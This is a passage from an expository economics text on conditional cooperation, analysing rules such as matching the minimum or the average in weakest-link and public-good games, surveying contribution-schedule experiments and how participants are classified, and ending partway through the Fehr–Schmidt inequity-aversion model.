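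Gudmundsson and Hougaard state the result for symmetric investment games in general, but the proof works only if a player loses money when she alone exceeds a common level. This holds in both games here, but it would fail in a game where a player's extra unit earned her more than it cost.

Economists have usually explained conditional cooperation by altruism or a taste for reciprocity. Here a player who cares only about her own payoff also has a reason to cooperate conditionally, because doing so lets her join whatever convention she meets. This protects her only when all the others share one rule, and a real group may contain a mixture. A rule can also satisfy conditional collaboration without being safe. If the other three invest 0, 0 and 20, a player who matches the maximum ends with 16, although she could have guaranteed herself 20 by keeping her tokens.

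### Payoff consistency

In groups of three or more, conditional collaboration leaves a great many rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard narrow them down with a second condition. Suppose two combinations of the others' investments, a_−i and a′_−i, would give a player the same payoff as each other whatever she did herself. Payoff consistency requires her to react to both in the same way:

if u_i(a_i, a_−i) = u_i(a_i, a′_−i) for every a_i, then R_i(a_−i) = R_i(a′_−i).

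Payoff consistency is a weak condition on its own. Every constant reaction satisfies it, and so does the best-reply rule if the player always breaks ties in the same way. It becomes powerful when a combination of unequal investments by the others is equivalent to one in which they all invest the same amount. Conditional collaboration fixes the player's reaction to the equal investments, and payoff consistency then requires the same reaction to the unequal ones.

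### Weakest-link games

In weakest-link games, matching the minimum is the best reply for every λ above 1. For example, if λ = 2 and two others invest 2 and 6, a player gets 2 by matching the minimum and 0 by matching the average.

Matching the minimum is also the only rule that meets both conditions. If m is the lowest investment among the others, a player who invests a_i receives λ times the smaller of a_i and m, minus a_i. The others' higher investments don't affect her payoff, so facing 2 and 6 is equivalent to facing 2 and 2. A conditional collaborator invests 2 when facing 2 and 2, so she also invests 2 when facing 2 and 6. The same reasoning applies to any other combination.

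When everyone matches the minimum, full investment is a reaction-function equilibrium. Each player then gets (λ − 1)H, the highest payoff anyone can get in this game, so no one can gain by changing her rule. The same is true if everyone matches the average, the median or the maximum, so the choice of rule matters only when somebody invests less than H.

Even then, a single low investor is not enough to make matching the minimum and matching the average lead to different outcomes. Suppose H is 6, one player always invests 2, and three others match the average, rounded down. A contract that starts from the maximum and applies the rules repeatedly takes the three matchers from 6 to 4, then 3, then 2, where they stay. Minimum-matchers would also end at 2. The outcomes differ if one player always invests 2, another always invests 6, and the remaining two match. Minimum-matchers would then invest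 2 and get 2 each, while average-matchers would invest 4 and get 0 each. The extra investment benefits nobody, because the common return still depends on the player who invests 2.

Matching the minimum is also safe, since the payoff is (λ − 1)m, which is never negative. A conditional collaborator who sometimes invests more than the minimum can lose for some values of λ. For example, investing 4 against 2 and 6 gives a payoff of 2λ − 4, which is a loss whenever λ is below 2. So a player can commit to matching the minimum without trusting anyone. Without binding rules, laboratory groups often fail to coordinate on high investment in these games. Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest that with such rules, even a large group of strangers could in principle coordinate on it at the first attempt.

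They also prove a stronger result for what they call high-risk weakest-link games, in which

1 < λ < H/(H − 1).

In these games, matching the minimum is the only rule that is weakly dominant against monotone play. This means that no other rule gives a player a higher payoff, whatever monotone rules the others use. The upper bound on λ makes it unprofitable to invest more than the others' minimum. Even in the most favourable case, where a player invests H and the lowest of the others invests H − 1, the payoff λ(H − 1) − H is negative.

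The proof starts from any fixed point where a rule other than the matching rule gives the player a positive payoff. Her investment cannot exceed the others' minimum at that point. If it equals the minimum, the matching rule has the same fixed point. If it is lower, she could raise it to the minimum. The other players would then keep or raise their investments, because their rules are monotone, and the group would settle at a fixed point with a higher minimum, which gives her a higher payoff.

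The bound is restrictive. With H = 6, λ has to be below 1.2, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard note that a well-known 1990 experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues corresponds to λ = 2. At that value, matching can do worse than always investing 6. Suppose there are two players and the other follows a monotone rule, investing 5 if she sees an investment of 6 and nothing otherwise. A matcher then ends at mutual zero and gets 0, while a player who always invests 6 gets 2 × 5 − 6 = 4. If λ were 1.1, investing 6 would yield −0.5 and matching would be better.

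The theorem also fails without the restriction to monotone rules. Let λ be 1.1, and suppose the other player responds to 5 by investing 6 and to anything else by investing nothing. In the best available outcome, the first player invests 5 and the other invests 6, so the first player needs a rule under which she responds to 6 with 5. But against somebody who always invests 6, she does best by responding with 6, so no single rule is best against both opponents.

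These limits weaken the recommendation only slightly, because for every λ above 1, matching the minimum is still the best reply and the only rule that meets both earlier conditions. Dominance would also mean that the player need not know the others' payoffs or guess which monotone rules they will choose.

### Public-good games

In a public-good game, the best reply is to invest nothing, and a player who does so doesn't copy the others when they agree. The argument for matching therefore has to come from the effect of her rule on what the others gain by investing. Return to four players with 20 tokens each and λ = 0.4. If S is the total invested by the other three, a player who invests a_i ends with

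20 − a_i + 0.4(a_i + S) = 20 − 0.6a_i + 0.4S.

The others' investments affect her payoff only through their total, S. If they invest 3, 6 and 12, the total is 21, the same as if they each invested 7. A conditional collaborator invests 7 when the others each invest 7, so payoff consistency requires her to invest 7 against 3, 6 and 12 as well. If they invest 3, 6 and 11, the total is 20, the same as if they invested 6, 7 and 7. She can then invest either 6 or 7.

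The theorem for public-good games is that a monotone rule is norm-proof and payoff consistent exactly when it matches the average of the others' investments, rounded up or down. A player following such a rule may round up at some totals and down at others, provided that she never invests less when the others' total rises. For example, she may round to the nearest token.

### Why the rounding matters

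Suppose four players each match the average of the others' investments, rounded down, and one of them considers committing to a constant investment of 15 instead. The contract starts the other three at 20. Each of them sees 15, 20 and 20, an average of 18.3, and moves to 18, then to 17, 16 and finally 15. Investments of 14 or 13 by all three would also be fixed points, but 15 is the best of these for everyone.

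Whatever c she chooses, the others end up there with her. She then gets

20 − c + 0.4 × 4c = 20 + 0.6c,

which is largest at c = 20, where it equals 32. She gains nothing by withholding tokens, and full investment is an equilibrium.

If all four players round up instead and one commits to 18, each of the others sees 18, 20 and 20, rounds the average of 19.3 up to 20, and stays at 20. The player who committed to 18 ends with 2 + 0.4 × 78 = 33.2. Committing to 19 would give her 32.6. Both are better than the 32 she gets when all four invest 20, so rounding up does not support full investment. Rounding to the nearest token doesn't either, because if she commits to 19, the others see an average of 19.7, round it to 20, and she again gets 32.6.

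Rounding up can also be unsafe. When the others invest 0, 0 and 1, a player who rounds up invests 1 and ends with 19.8, less than the 20 she could have guaranteed. Rounding down is safe for every λ in the permitted range. With λ = 0.4, if she invests m, the others must have invested at least 3m in total, so her return is at least 1.6m.

The sums at stake are small and depend on the size of the unit. If players could invest hundredths of a token, the best deviation from rounding up would gain 0.012 tokens instead of 1.2. With exact averages and no units, the others would lower their investments all the way to the level of any player who kept investing a smaller, constant amount. Gudmundsson and Hougaard have good reason to favour rounding down, but the choice between rounding up and down would hardly matter if players could invest very small amounts.

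### Matching the minimum in a public-good game

A group that matches the minimum can sustain full investment too. If three players match the minimum and the fourth commits to investing c, the three drop to c at once, and the fourth again gets 20 + 0.6c. Matching the minimum is also safe and norm-proof. It fails only payoff consistency, because a player who uses it invests 3 when the others invest 3, 6 and 12, but 7 when they invest 7, 7 and 7, although the others' total is 21 in both cases.

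Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, study a minimum rule in a one-shot public-good game with four participants. Each proposes a common minimum investment, and the lowest proposal binds them all. If the participants are identical and λ = 0.4, each gets 20 plus 0.6 times the lowest proposal, provided nobody invests more than she has to. Proposing 20 is then weakly dominant. If someone else proposes less, a player's own proposal has no effect, and if hers is the lowest, raising it raises everyone's investment. A high proposal never obliges her to invest more than the others.

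The parties in their experiment differ in what they own and what they gain from the project, and the theory predicts efficient investment if at least three take part. Groups using this rule invested much more than groups whose members committed individually. *Fundraising through Competition* (Orzen, 2008) reports that a similar "lowest common denominator" scheme reached fully efficient outcomes towards the end of an experiment.

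Participation is voluntary in Schmidt and Ockenfels's game, so a player can free-ride by staying out, which a reaction function would prevent. In the example with λ = 0.4, three participants still gain from binding one another, because each receives 1.2 when each of them invests one token. A fourth player can stay out, invest nothing and end with 44. If the three had instead committed to matching the lowest investment in the whole group, they would have invested nothing either.

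Closing the gap also lets one person who will not invest, for whatever reason, prevent everybody else from investing. Schmidt and Ockenfels raise this concern about climate agreements. Among 192 countries some will always be unwilling, so they suggest that a smaller club of major economies might start alone and bring others in later. Matching the average does not solve this problem when the rest of the group are all matchers. With one free rider and three players who round the average down, the contract lowers the three players' investments from 20 to 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.

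### When some players invest unconditionally

The two rules lead to different outcomes once the group contains an unconditional contributor. Suppose one player always invests nothing, another always invests 20, and the remaining two match. If the matchers follow the average of the other three players, each invests x = (0 + 20 + x)/3, so x = 10. If they follow the minimum, they invest nothing.

| | Matchers follow the average | Matchers follow the minimum |
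|---|---|---|
| **Free rider** | 36 | 28 |
| **Full contributor** | 16 | 8 |
| **Each matcher** | 26 | 28 |
| **Group total** | 104 | 92 |

The group is 12 better off in total with average-matchers, but the matchers themselves lose 2 each. The free rider and the full contributor gain 8 each.

If averages are rounded down, investments of 9 by both matchers are also a fixed point, because the average of 0, 20 and 9 is 9.7. The matchers prefer this fixed point, which earns them 26.2 each, but the other two players prefer 10. So the players no longer agree on the best fixed point, which they must for an equilibrium. A contract that starts from the maximum would settle on 10.

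The two rules differ more in the free rider's incentives than in the totals. Suppose she invests c tokens while the full contributor still invests 20. Each average-matcher then invests (20 + c)/2, so each token she adds brings in one more from the two matchers together. The total rises by 2, which returns only 0.8 to her for the token she invested. Her payoff is 36 − 0.2c, so she does best by investing nothing. With minimum-matchers, each token she adds brings in two more. The total rises by 3, which returns 1.2 to her. Her payoff is 28 + 0.2c, so she does best by investing all 20.

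Average-matching deters a free rider when everyone else matches, but in this group it fails if even one player contributes unconditionally. Minimum-matching still deters the free rider in that case. A player who expects the free rider to respond to incentives therefore has a good reason to match the minimum. If she thinks the free rider will never contribute and she cares about the group's total, she should prefer to match the average.

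Gudmundsson and Hougaard describe matching the average as a reasonable rule of thumb, not as the best choice in every group. They acknowledge that a player would do better to free ride if the others contribute unconditionally. An evolutionary simulation in their appendix also favours rules close to matching the average.

### The high-risk public-good game

They offer one more argument for the average, which uses a different standard. Among all safe investments, a player might choose the one that maximises the group's total payoff. Since every token invested raises that total, this means choosing the highest safe investment. In high-risk public-good games, where

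1/n < λ < H/(nH − 1),

the highest safe investment is the average of the others' investments, rounded down.

For four players with 20 tokens, these bounds are 0.25 and 20/79, or about 0.253. The usual laboratory value of 0.4 is far above this range. Players also gain little from cooperating within it, since full investment by everyone would raise each player's payoff from 20 to at most about 20.25. Smaller units of investment narrow the range further. With hundredths of a token, the upper bound falls to about 0.25003.

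At λ = 0.4, the standard instead recommends investing twice the average of the others' investments, up to the limit of 20. An investment is safe if 0.4(a_i + S) is at least a_i, so a_i can be as high as 2S/3, which is twice the average because S is three times the average. If the others invest 5 each, a player can invest 10 and still end with 20. But a group in which everyone doubled the average would be easy to exploit. If one player commits to zero, the other three each see an average of 13.3, double it, and stay at the limit of 20, so she ends with 44. In the usual laboratory game, then, this standard selects a rule that does not discourage free riding, and the theorem does not support matching the average.

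By the same standard, players in weakest-link games should match the minimum whenever λ is above 1. Investing more than the others' minimum adds nothing to the return, and investing less reduces the group's return by more than the player saves.

### Who might reject payoff consistency

The case for preferring the average to the minimum in ordinary public-good games therefore depends mainly on payoff consistency. Gudmundsson and Hougaard defend this condition on the grounds that a player's reaction should depend above all on her own payoffs. But the condition compares her payoffs while holding the others' investments fixed, and the purpose of a binding rule is to change what the others do. In the mixed group above, even a player who cares only about her own money can have reason to answer 0, 10 and 20 differently from 10, 10 and 10, because a low answer to the first combination gives the player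 at zero a reason to invest more.

The condition is also sensitive to the exact form of the game. If the common return in a public-good game depended almost entirely on the total but very slightly on the lowest investment, facing investments of 0, 10 and 20 would no longer be equivalent to facing three investments of 10. The two conditions together would then permit all sixteen reactions from 0 to 15, instead of recommending only one. The theorem for weakest-link games is open to the same objection, but in those games the best reply gives an independent reason to match the minimum.

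One practical advantage of matching the average is that a player needs to know only the total, as when a charity publishes the sum it has raised. To match the minimum, she or her contract must observe every individual investment.

People who care about fairness have another reason to reject the condition. If all four players invest 10, each earns 26. If one player invests 10 while the others invest 0, 10 and 20, she still earns 26, but they earn 36, 26 and 16. She might want to invest less in the second case if she resents earning less than a free rider, or more if she wants to support the full contributor.

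In *Human cooperation in groups* (2015), Van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues tested how people react to such differences. They asked 240 participants, mostly students, what they would contribute for ten combinations of contributions by three others, in a game with λ = 0.5. Six of the combinations formed three pairs with the same average but a different spread, such as 10, 10 and 10 against 0, 10 and 20. The researchers excluded 22 people who always contributed the same amount. Of the rest, only 14.7% gave the same amount for both combinations in all three pairs. Another 39.9% gave less for the wider spread in at least one pair and never gave more for it, while 25.2% did the reverse. The remaining 20.2% gave less for the wider spread in some pairs and more in others.

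The test is strict. One differing answer in three pairs was enough to violate payoff consistency, and some of those answers may have been careless. The 22 people left out would also have passed, and including them raises the share to 22.5%, though nearly all of them were free riders. Still, most participants reacted to something besides the total. In an experiment by Hartig, Irlenbusch and Kölle (2014), most conditional cooperators responded mainly to the average, but more people followed the bad example of a low contributor than the good example of a high one. A rule between the minimum and the average may be closer to what such people would choose for themselves.

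## Experiments that ask people for a full contribution schedule

Economists can learn what rule a person would follow by asking her to write down how much she would contribute for each amount the others might contribute. Most evidence on conditional cooperation in one-shot games comes from one version of this procedure, which Fischbacher and colleagues introduced in 2001. Half of their participants contributed more when the others contributed more, and the share averaged about 60% in later experiments. Far fewer people match the others exactly, and how many count as conditional cooperators depends partly on how researchers classify the schedules.

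### The 2001 design

Participants played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and λ = 0.4. Each participant chose an unconditional contribution and filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each rounded average of the others' contributions. A random draw then determined whose table took effect, so both decisions could affect a participant's earnings.

Morone and Temerario (2016), in *Are dyads conditionally cooperative?*, repeated the experiment in Italy and explained the draw to their participants with an example. Suppose the three unconditional contributions are 0, 2 and 4, which average 2. The fourth member contributes whatever she wrote in the row for 2. If she wrote 1, the total is 7 and everyone receives 2.8 from the project, so she ends with 21.8, including the tokens she kept. If she wrote 19, the total is 25 and everyone receives 10, so she ends with 11. If she had written 0, she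 would have ended with 22.4.

Each token a person contributes lowers her own payoff by 0.6 whatever the others do, so someone who wants only to maximise her own payoff enters zero in all 21 rows.

She should also contribute nothing unconditionally if she expects the others to match the average. If the draw picks someone else, her unconditional contribution affects the average that person responds to. But one extra token from her raises the rounded average by at most 1, so a person who matches the average adds at most one token in response. Those two tokens return only 0.8 to her, less than the 1 she gave up. She could gain only if the other person's entries jumped by two tokens or more from one row to the next.

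Matching the others' contributions costs a participant little in expectation, because her table counts only if the draw picks her, which happens with probability 1/4. Even then, only one row counts. If the others contribute 8 on average, matching them costs her 4.8 points when her table counts, or 1.2 points in expectation. The schedules are therefore evidence of what people do when a small amount of real money is at stake.

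### What the participants wrote

The experiment had 44 participants. Of these, 22, or 50%, were conditional cooperators and 13, or 30%, were free riders. Another six, or 14%, had hump-shaped schedules, which rose until the others contributed about half their tokens and then fell. The remaining three fitted no pattern. With a sample this small, the margin of error for the share of conditional cooperators is about 15 percentage points either way.

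Most of the conditional cooperators had a selfish bias, contributing somewhat less than the average they were responding to. Only four of the 22 matched it exactly. *Conditional cooperation and group size* (Li and Noussair, 2023) reports a similar bias among 66 students in Arizona. Those who cooperated conditionally throughout the experiment contributed, on average, about 0.78 tokens more for each extra token in the others' average.

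Because of this bias, most conditional cooperators did not follow the rules that Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend. Someone who enters 8 in the row for 10 violates the condition of conditional collaboration, so only the four exact matchers satisfied it in every row. But the theory's reason for matching did not apply to the participants, since their schedules could not change what anyone else contributed.

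### What the table leaves out

A complete rule for a group of four would cover 9,261 combinations of the others' contributions, which the table reduces to 21 rows. The row for an average of 7 covers the 748 combinations that total 20, 21 or 22, including both 7, 7 and 7 and 0, 0 and 20. A participant who would contribute 7 in the first case and nothing in the second cannot express this in the table.

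The standard table shows people only the average of the others' contributions, so someone who wants to match the minimum has to guess it. Because the minimum can never exceed the average, her entries will tend to fall below the averages in the table, and researchers could mistake her rule for a selfish bias. Li and Noussair write that participants in all the experiments in the literature could respond only to the average, but Van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues showed people three separate contributions.

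Only one schedule per group takes effect, so the results show how a person would respond to given contributions, but not how much a group would end up contributing if all four members responded to each other.

### Disputes over who counts as a conditional cooperator

Fischbacher and colleagues counted participants as free riders only if they entered zero in every row. They counted participants as conditional cooperators if their contributions had a positive rank correlation with the others' contributions that was statistically significant at the 1% level. A rank correlation measures whether higher contributions by the others go with higher contributions by the participant, regardless of the amounts. The researchers identified hump-shaped schedules by eye.

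Because the test doesn't measure how much people contribute, it can classify someone who gives almost nothing as a conditional cooperator. Suppose a participant enters 0 in the rows from 0 to 10 and 1 in the rows from 11 to 20. The rank correlation is 0.87, which easily passes the test, although she never gives more than one of her 20 tokens.

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 people, and noticed that researchers had not always applied the criteria in the same way. They proposed new definitions to settle the ambiguous cases. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in a paper also titled *Conditional cooperation*, describe the new scheme as having five types:

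- free riders, who contribute nothing in any row
- conditional cooperators, whose contributions rise with those of the others
- unconditional cooperators, who contribute the same positive amount in every row
- triangle cooperators, whose schedules are hump-shaped
- others, who fit none of these patterns.

The scheme uses the ordinary Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the entries follow a straight line, instead of the rank correlation.

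With these definitions, Thöni and Volk largely confirmed the 2001 findings. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and very few people contributed a constant positive amount. Li and Noussair report that the share of conditional cooperators in the studies Thöni and Volk reviewed ranged from 40.7% to 77.6%, with a mean of 61.7%. That mean is the best single estimate available for the standard procedure, because it comes from applying one set of definitions to a large body of data.

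The new definitions do not address how much a person must contribute to count as a cooperator. The participant who never gives more than one token still has a rising schedule. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) argues that someone who consistently contributes less than the others is a conditional free rider, and that only people who at least match the others are cooperators.

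The same paper lists many other disagreements. Some researchers still classify people as free riders if they contribute one token, while others set a limit of 10% or 20% of the endowment on average, or 25% in any row. Some count any constant positive contribution as unconditional cooperation, while others require people to contribute their whole endowment. A person who always gives two of her 20 tokens could therefore be classified as an unconditional cooperator in one study and a free rider in another.

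Drawing the line at exact matching also has a drawback. Someone who contributes 19 when the others average 20, and matches them in every other row, counts as a conditional free rider, although she behaves almost like an exact matcher and very unlike someone who contributes nothing. The stricter label helps predict whether contributions will decline when people respond to each other, since even small shortfalls can accumulate, but it poorly describes how much a person is willing to give.

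### Grouping schedules by distance

Researchers can also derive the types from the schedules. The *Online appendix for Identifying discrete behavioural types* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2018) details one such analysis, published in 2019. The analysis covers 551 people from six experiments in four countries, all with groups of four, 20 tokens and λ = 0.4. Of the 397 different schedules these people wrote, only two were common: zero everywhere (86 people) and an exact match of the average (44 people, or 8%). Another 381 people each wrote a schedule nobody else chose.

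The analysis measures how far apart two schedules are by adding up the differences between their entries, row by row. Contributing nothing and matching exactly are 210 tokens apart over the 21 rows, and always contributing half the average lies midway between them. A clustering method starts with every schedule in a group of its own. It then repeatedly merges two groups, choosing the pair whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. The researchers compared the results for different numbers of groups and settled on five:

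| Group | Typical schedule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Own-maximisers** | Contribute nothing | 25.8% |
| **Strong conditional cooperators** | Match the average | 38.8% |
| **Weak conditional cooperators** | Contribute about half the average | 18.9% |
| **Unconditional high contributors** | Contribute all or most tokens in every row | 4.7% |
| **Others** | Various, often near half the endowment | 11.8% |

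Hump-shaped contributors do not form a group of their own here. Of the 39 people the older criteria put in that category, 25 had schedules closer on average to those of another type than to those of the others in the category. The division between strong and weak conditional cooperators has more support, because it predicts choices that the clustering did not use. Strong conditional cooperators contributed 10.0 tokens unconditionally on average and weak ones 8.2, a statistically significant difference.

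Eichenseer and Moser found further support in an online experiment with 232 Americans. Besides filling in the usual table, the participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second mover could respond to the first mover's choice. Each player got 20 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected, while a lone defector got 30 and the other player got nothing. Of the strong conditional cooperators, 80% returned cooperation and answered defection with defection, compared with only half of the weak ones.

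Their experiment also lets us compare the two classifications on the same people. Under Thöni and Volk's definitions, 79.3% of them fall into a single category of conditional cooperators. Clustering divides almost the same share into strong (40.1%) and weak (38.8%) conditional cooperators. The same schedules can therefore lead one study to report that four in five people cooperate conditionally and another to report that two in five do so strongly.

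### How many people come close to matching exactly

Estimates of the share of people who match the average, exactly or nearly, differ even between versions of the same study. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy put the share at about one-quarter in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (2020) and at 38.8% in the published version (2022).

The higher figure is the share of strong conditional cooperators among the 551 people in the clustering analysis. Only 44 of the 214 people in that group matched exactly. The lower figure is close to the 27.0% that the team found in a new experiment with 148 people in Britain. There they replaced clustering with a fixed rule, which assigns each schedule to the nearest of five simple patterns. The same rule gives 27.3% for the 2001 experiment, and 32.9% and 38.2% for two later ones.

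The word "nearly" is used loosely in these figures. The rule counts a person as strong if her schedule is closer to exact matching than to half matching, so someone who always contributes a fixed fraction of the average qualifies when that fraction is above three-quarters. For example, someone who contributes 16 when the others average 20 can qualify. In the four samples, only 7% to 11% of people matched exactly. A reasonable range for those who come fairly close is 27% to 39%, if "fairly close" allows a shortfall of up to about a quarter.

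### Group size

Most experiments use groups of four, which leaves open whether people respond the same way to one other person as to the average of many. Li and Noussair had each of their 66 participants fill in a table for groups of two, four and eight, without learning any results until the end. They set λ at 0.7 throughout, so a contributed token was worth 1.4 in total to a group of two and 5.6 to a group of eight. Three students then classified the schedules by looking at graphs, and each schedule was given the type that at least two of them chose.

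| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperators** | 45.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| **Free riders** | 25.8% | 18.2% | 16.7% |
| **Hump-shaped** | 13.6% | 13.6% | 19.7% |
| **Average unconditional contribution** | 4.9 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed, and two-thirds of the participants kept the same type in all three sizes. The differences between the distributions of types were not statistically significant, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The fall in free riding, for example, was only from 17 people to 11.

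Unconditional contributions rose with group size, while the schedules stayed much the same. Li and Noussair therefore infer that conditional cooperators expected members of larger groups to contribute more, as they in fact did. The rise also makes it less likely that participants copied their answers from one table to the next without noticing the change in group size.

The results also help to explain the selfish bias. In a group of two, the average is the other player's contribution, so a person who wants to match the minimum doesn't have to guess it. If such guesses caused most of the bias, it should disappear in pairs and grow with group size. But among participants who cooperated conditionally in all three group sizes, the average slope of the schedules was 0.76 in groups of two, 0.78 in groups of four and 0.80 in groups of eight. Most of the bias must therefore have another source,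 such as a wish to keep a little more for oneself.

### Pairs who decide together

Firms, households and governments often decide jointly, and in many other games teams come closer than individuals to the self-interested solution. Morone and Temerario tested whether this also holds for contribution schedules, using 32 pairs of students. Each pair acted as a single player with 20 tokens, in a group with three other pairs. Eleven pairs (34.4%) were conditional cooperators, six were free riders and seven had hump-shaped schedules. No pair exactly matched the average contribution of the other pairs in its group.

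Morone and Temerario conclude that pairs behave much like individuals, because conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding did not increase. The share of conditional cooperators is lower than in most experiments with individuals, but the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. They ran no sessions with individuals from the same university, so the difference could be due to the students they recruited as much as to the joint decision.

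### Countries and types of participant

Morone and Temerario also report the results of Kocher and colleagues (2008), who ran the experiment in three countries. Conditional cooperators made up 80.6% of participants in the United States, 44.4% in Austria and 41.7% in Japan. Free riders made up 8.3%, 22.2% and 36.1% respectively. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about as many conditional cooperators in Russia as Fischbacher and colleagues had in Switzerland, although the shares of the other types differed.

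Within the United States, estimates of the share of conditional cooperators run from less than half in Li and Noussair's experiment to about 80% in the other two, so these figures are weak evidence of national characteristics. The experiments differed in their participants, the value of λ and the method of classification. The three students who classified the Arizona schedules by eye left between 15% and 20% of them in the residual category, where a correlation test might have found more conditional cooperators.

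*New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* reports one of the highest estimates of conditional cooperation, from a recent Hungarian online survey. Of the 265 respondents, 80.4% were conditional cooperators by the 2001 criteria and 6.8% were free riders. The share who matched exactly was 42.6%, about four times the share in the laboratory. By the paper's stricter standard, 60.7% were conditional or unconditional cooperators.

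The respondents received no payment, so matching cost them nothing. The paper cites several studies in which payment did not affect contributions, but the number of exact matchers could change even if the average contribution did not. When no money is at stake, people may find it easiest to copy the number they are shown. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how many people would match exactly with their own money.

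The following table shows how much the estimates vary. The first four rows come from laboratories and the last two from online studies. The definition of conditional cooperation differs somewhat between rows.

| Study | Sample | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Exact matchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 people, Switzerland | 50.0% | 29.5% | 9.1% |
| Fallucchi and colleagues | 148 people, Britain | 52.7% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
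| Li and Noussair | 66 students, United States, groups of four | 48.5% | 18.2% | – |
| Morone and Temerario | 32 pairs, Italy | 34.4% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Eichenseer and Moser | 232 people, United States | 79.3% | 13.8% | – |
| *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* | 265 people, Hungary, unpaid | 80.4% | 6.8% | 42.6% |

Estimates of conditional cooperation among individuals run from about 40% to about 80%, but few of these samples represent a whole population. The Hungarian paper compares its results with those of many earlier studies and finds only one representative sample among them, from Denmark. Most of the other samples consist of university students, and most come from the United States, Britain, Switzerland or Germany. The estimates show that conditional cooperation is common in many groups of participants, but not how common it is in the general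 public of any of these countries, except perhaps Denmark.

### Whether a person keeps the same type

Classifying people by type is more useful if they keep the same type over time. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, review several studies that tested the same people more than once. Volk and colleagues tested participants three times over five months, and half had the same type each time. When Gächter and colleagues repeated two versions of the public-good game after four months, 66% of people kept their type in one version and 59% in the other. In other experiments, conditional cooperation became less common with repetition.

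Thöni and Volk found similar shares of conditional cooperators in public-good games with different returns and group sizes. But comparisons between studies can hide changes in how individuals behave. Baader and colleagues therefore gave each participant eight versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves second. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500. A second mover who defected against a cooperator got 600 or 800, depending on the version, and the cooperator got between 20 and 180.

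The share of people who returned cooperation and answered defection with defection varied across the eight games, from 27% to 48% among 138 online workers and from 28% to 48% among 152 students in Nottingham. More than 70% of the participants in each sample changed their strategy at least once. Participants were more likely to cooperate conditionally when defecting would gain them less and when it would hurt the first mover more. A person who returns cooperation when defecting would earn her an extra 100 points may well defect when it would earn her an extra 300.

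## Whether people follow the average, the median or the minimum

The standard contribution schedule shows a person only the average of the others' contributions, so it cannot reveal which feature of those contributions she follows. Theories about why people contribute predict different answers. In several experiments, participants could respond to each contribution separately. Conditional cooperators in one-shot public-good games follow the average more often than the minimum or the median, but a low contributor lowers their contributions by more than a high contributor raises them.

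### What a person owes to those who contribute

Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, tries to explain why people voluntarily pay for services such as the British lifeboats, which rescue people whether or not they have paid. He supposes that people pursue their own interests but think it wrong to take a free ride while others contribute. In his theory, each member of a group is obliged to contribute at least the smaller of two amounts: what she would most like every member, herself included, to contribute, and the lowest contribution among the other members.

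In the public-good game with four players, 20 tokens each and λ = 0.4, if everyone contributes one token, each player gives up 1 and gets back 1.6. Each player would therefore like everyone to contribute all 20. If the others contribute 8 each, she is obliged to contribute 8. All four contributing 8 is therefore an equilibrium, because each player meets her obligation and has no reason to give more.

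The same is true of every common level from 0 to 20. Reciprocity thus gives the public-good game the same range of equilibria as the weakest-link game, and the same difficulty. Everyone would be better off at 20, but no one is obliged to contribute more unless the others do. Sugden calls this an assurance problem, because each person would contribute more if she knew that the others would too.

When people differ in how much they value the project, Sugden finds an equilibrium by starting with everyone at zero. At each step, the largest group whose members would all gain from a small joint increase raises its contributions, and the process stops when no such group remains. Those who care most about the project then give less than they would like everyone to give, because the others would not match them. Sugden proves that the group always provides too little unless all its members want the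 same common contribution, and even then they may contribute less than that.

The principle applies to any collection of people, so a player can owe more to some of the others than she owes to the whole group. Suppose that λ is 0.4 and the other three players contribute 3, 6 and 12. She owes 3 to the group of four. But she also forms a group of three with the players who contributed 6 and 12. If each of the three contributes a token, she gets back 1.2, so she would like all of them to contribute 20, and she owes them 6. She owes nothing in a pair with the player who contributed 12, because she would get back only 0.8 if each contributed a token. Her largest obligation is therefore 6, the median of the others' contributions.

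The same principle leads to a different rule when the return is different. If λ were 0.3, only the whole group could gain from contributing together, and she would owe the minimum, 3. If λ were 0.75, even two people could gain, and she would owe the maximum, 12. Croson's *Theories of Commitment, Altruism and Reciprocity* (2007) describes Sugden's principle as a rule for matching the minimum, which is correct only when no group smaller than the whole can gain.

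### Altruism and Kantian commitment

Theories of altruism predict that a person will contribute less when others contribute more. An altruist cares about how much the project benefits other people, and the others' contributions already provide part of that benefit. In the simplest case, she wants the total to reach a certain level, say 30 tokens, so she gives 12 if the others give 18 and 6 if they give 24. If she also enjoys the act of giving, which economists call warm glow, she reduces her contribution by less than the others increase theirs.

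A person who follows Kantian commitment contributes what she would like everyone to contribute, whatever the others do. With λ = 0.4, she enters 20 in every row of the schedule. Sugden doubts that many people would accept such a demanding rule, since it requires them to contribute for the benefit of others who refuse to help them.

Most contribution schedules in one-shot experiments rise with the others' contributions, and very few people contribute a constant positive amount. This is strong evidence against altruism or Kantian commitment as the main explanation. It supports reciprocity in a broad sense, but schedules can rise whether people follow the minimum, the median or the average.

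### Aversion to unequal payoffs

A person may also match others because she dislikes earning more or less than they do. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of this in 1999. For three players, player 1's utility is

U_1 = π_1 − (α/2) · (total amount by which others are ahead of her) − (β/2) · (total amount by which she is ahead of others).

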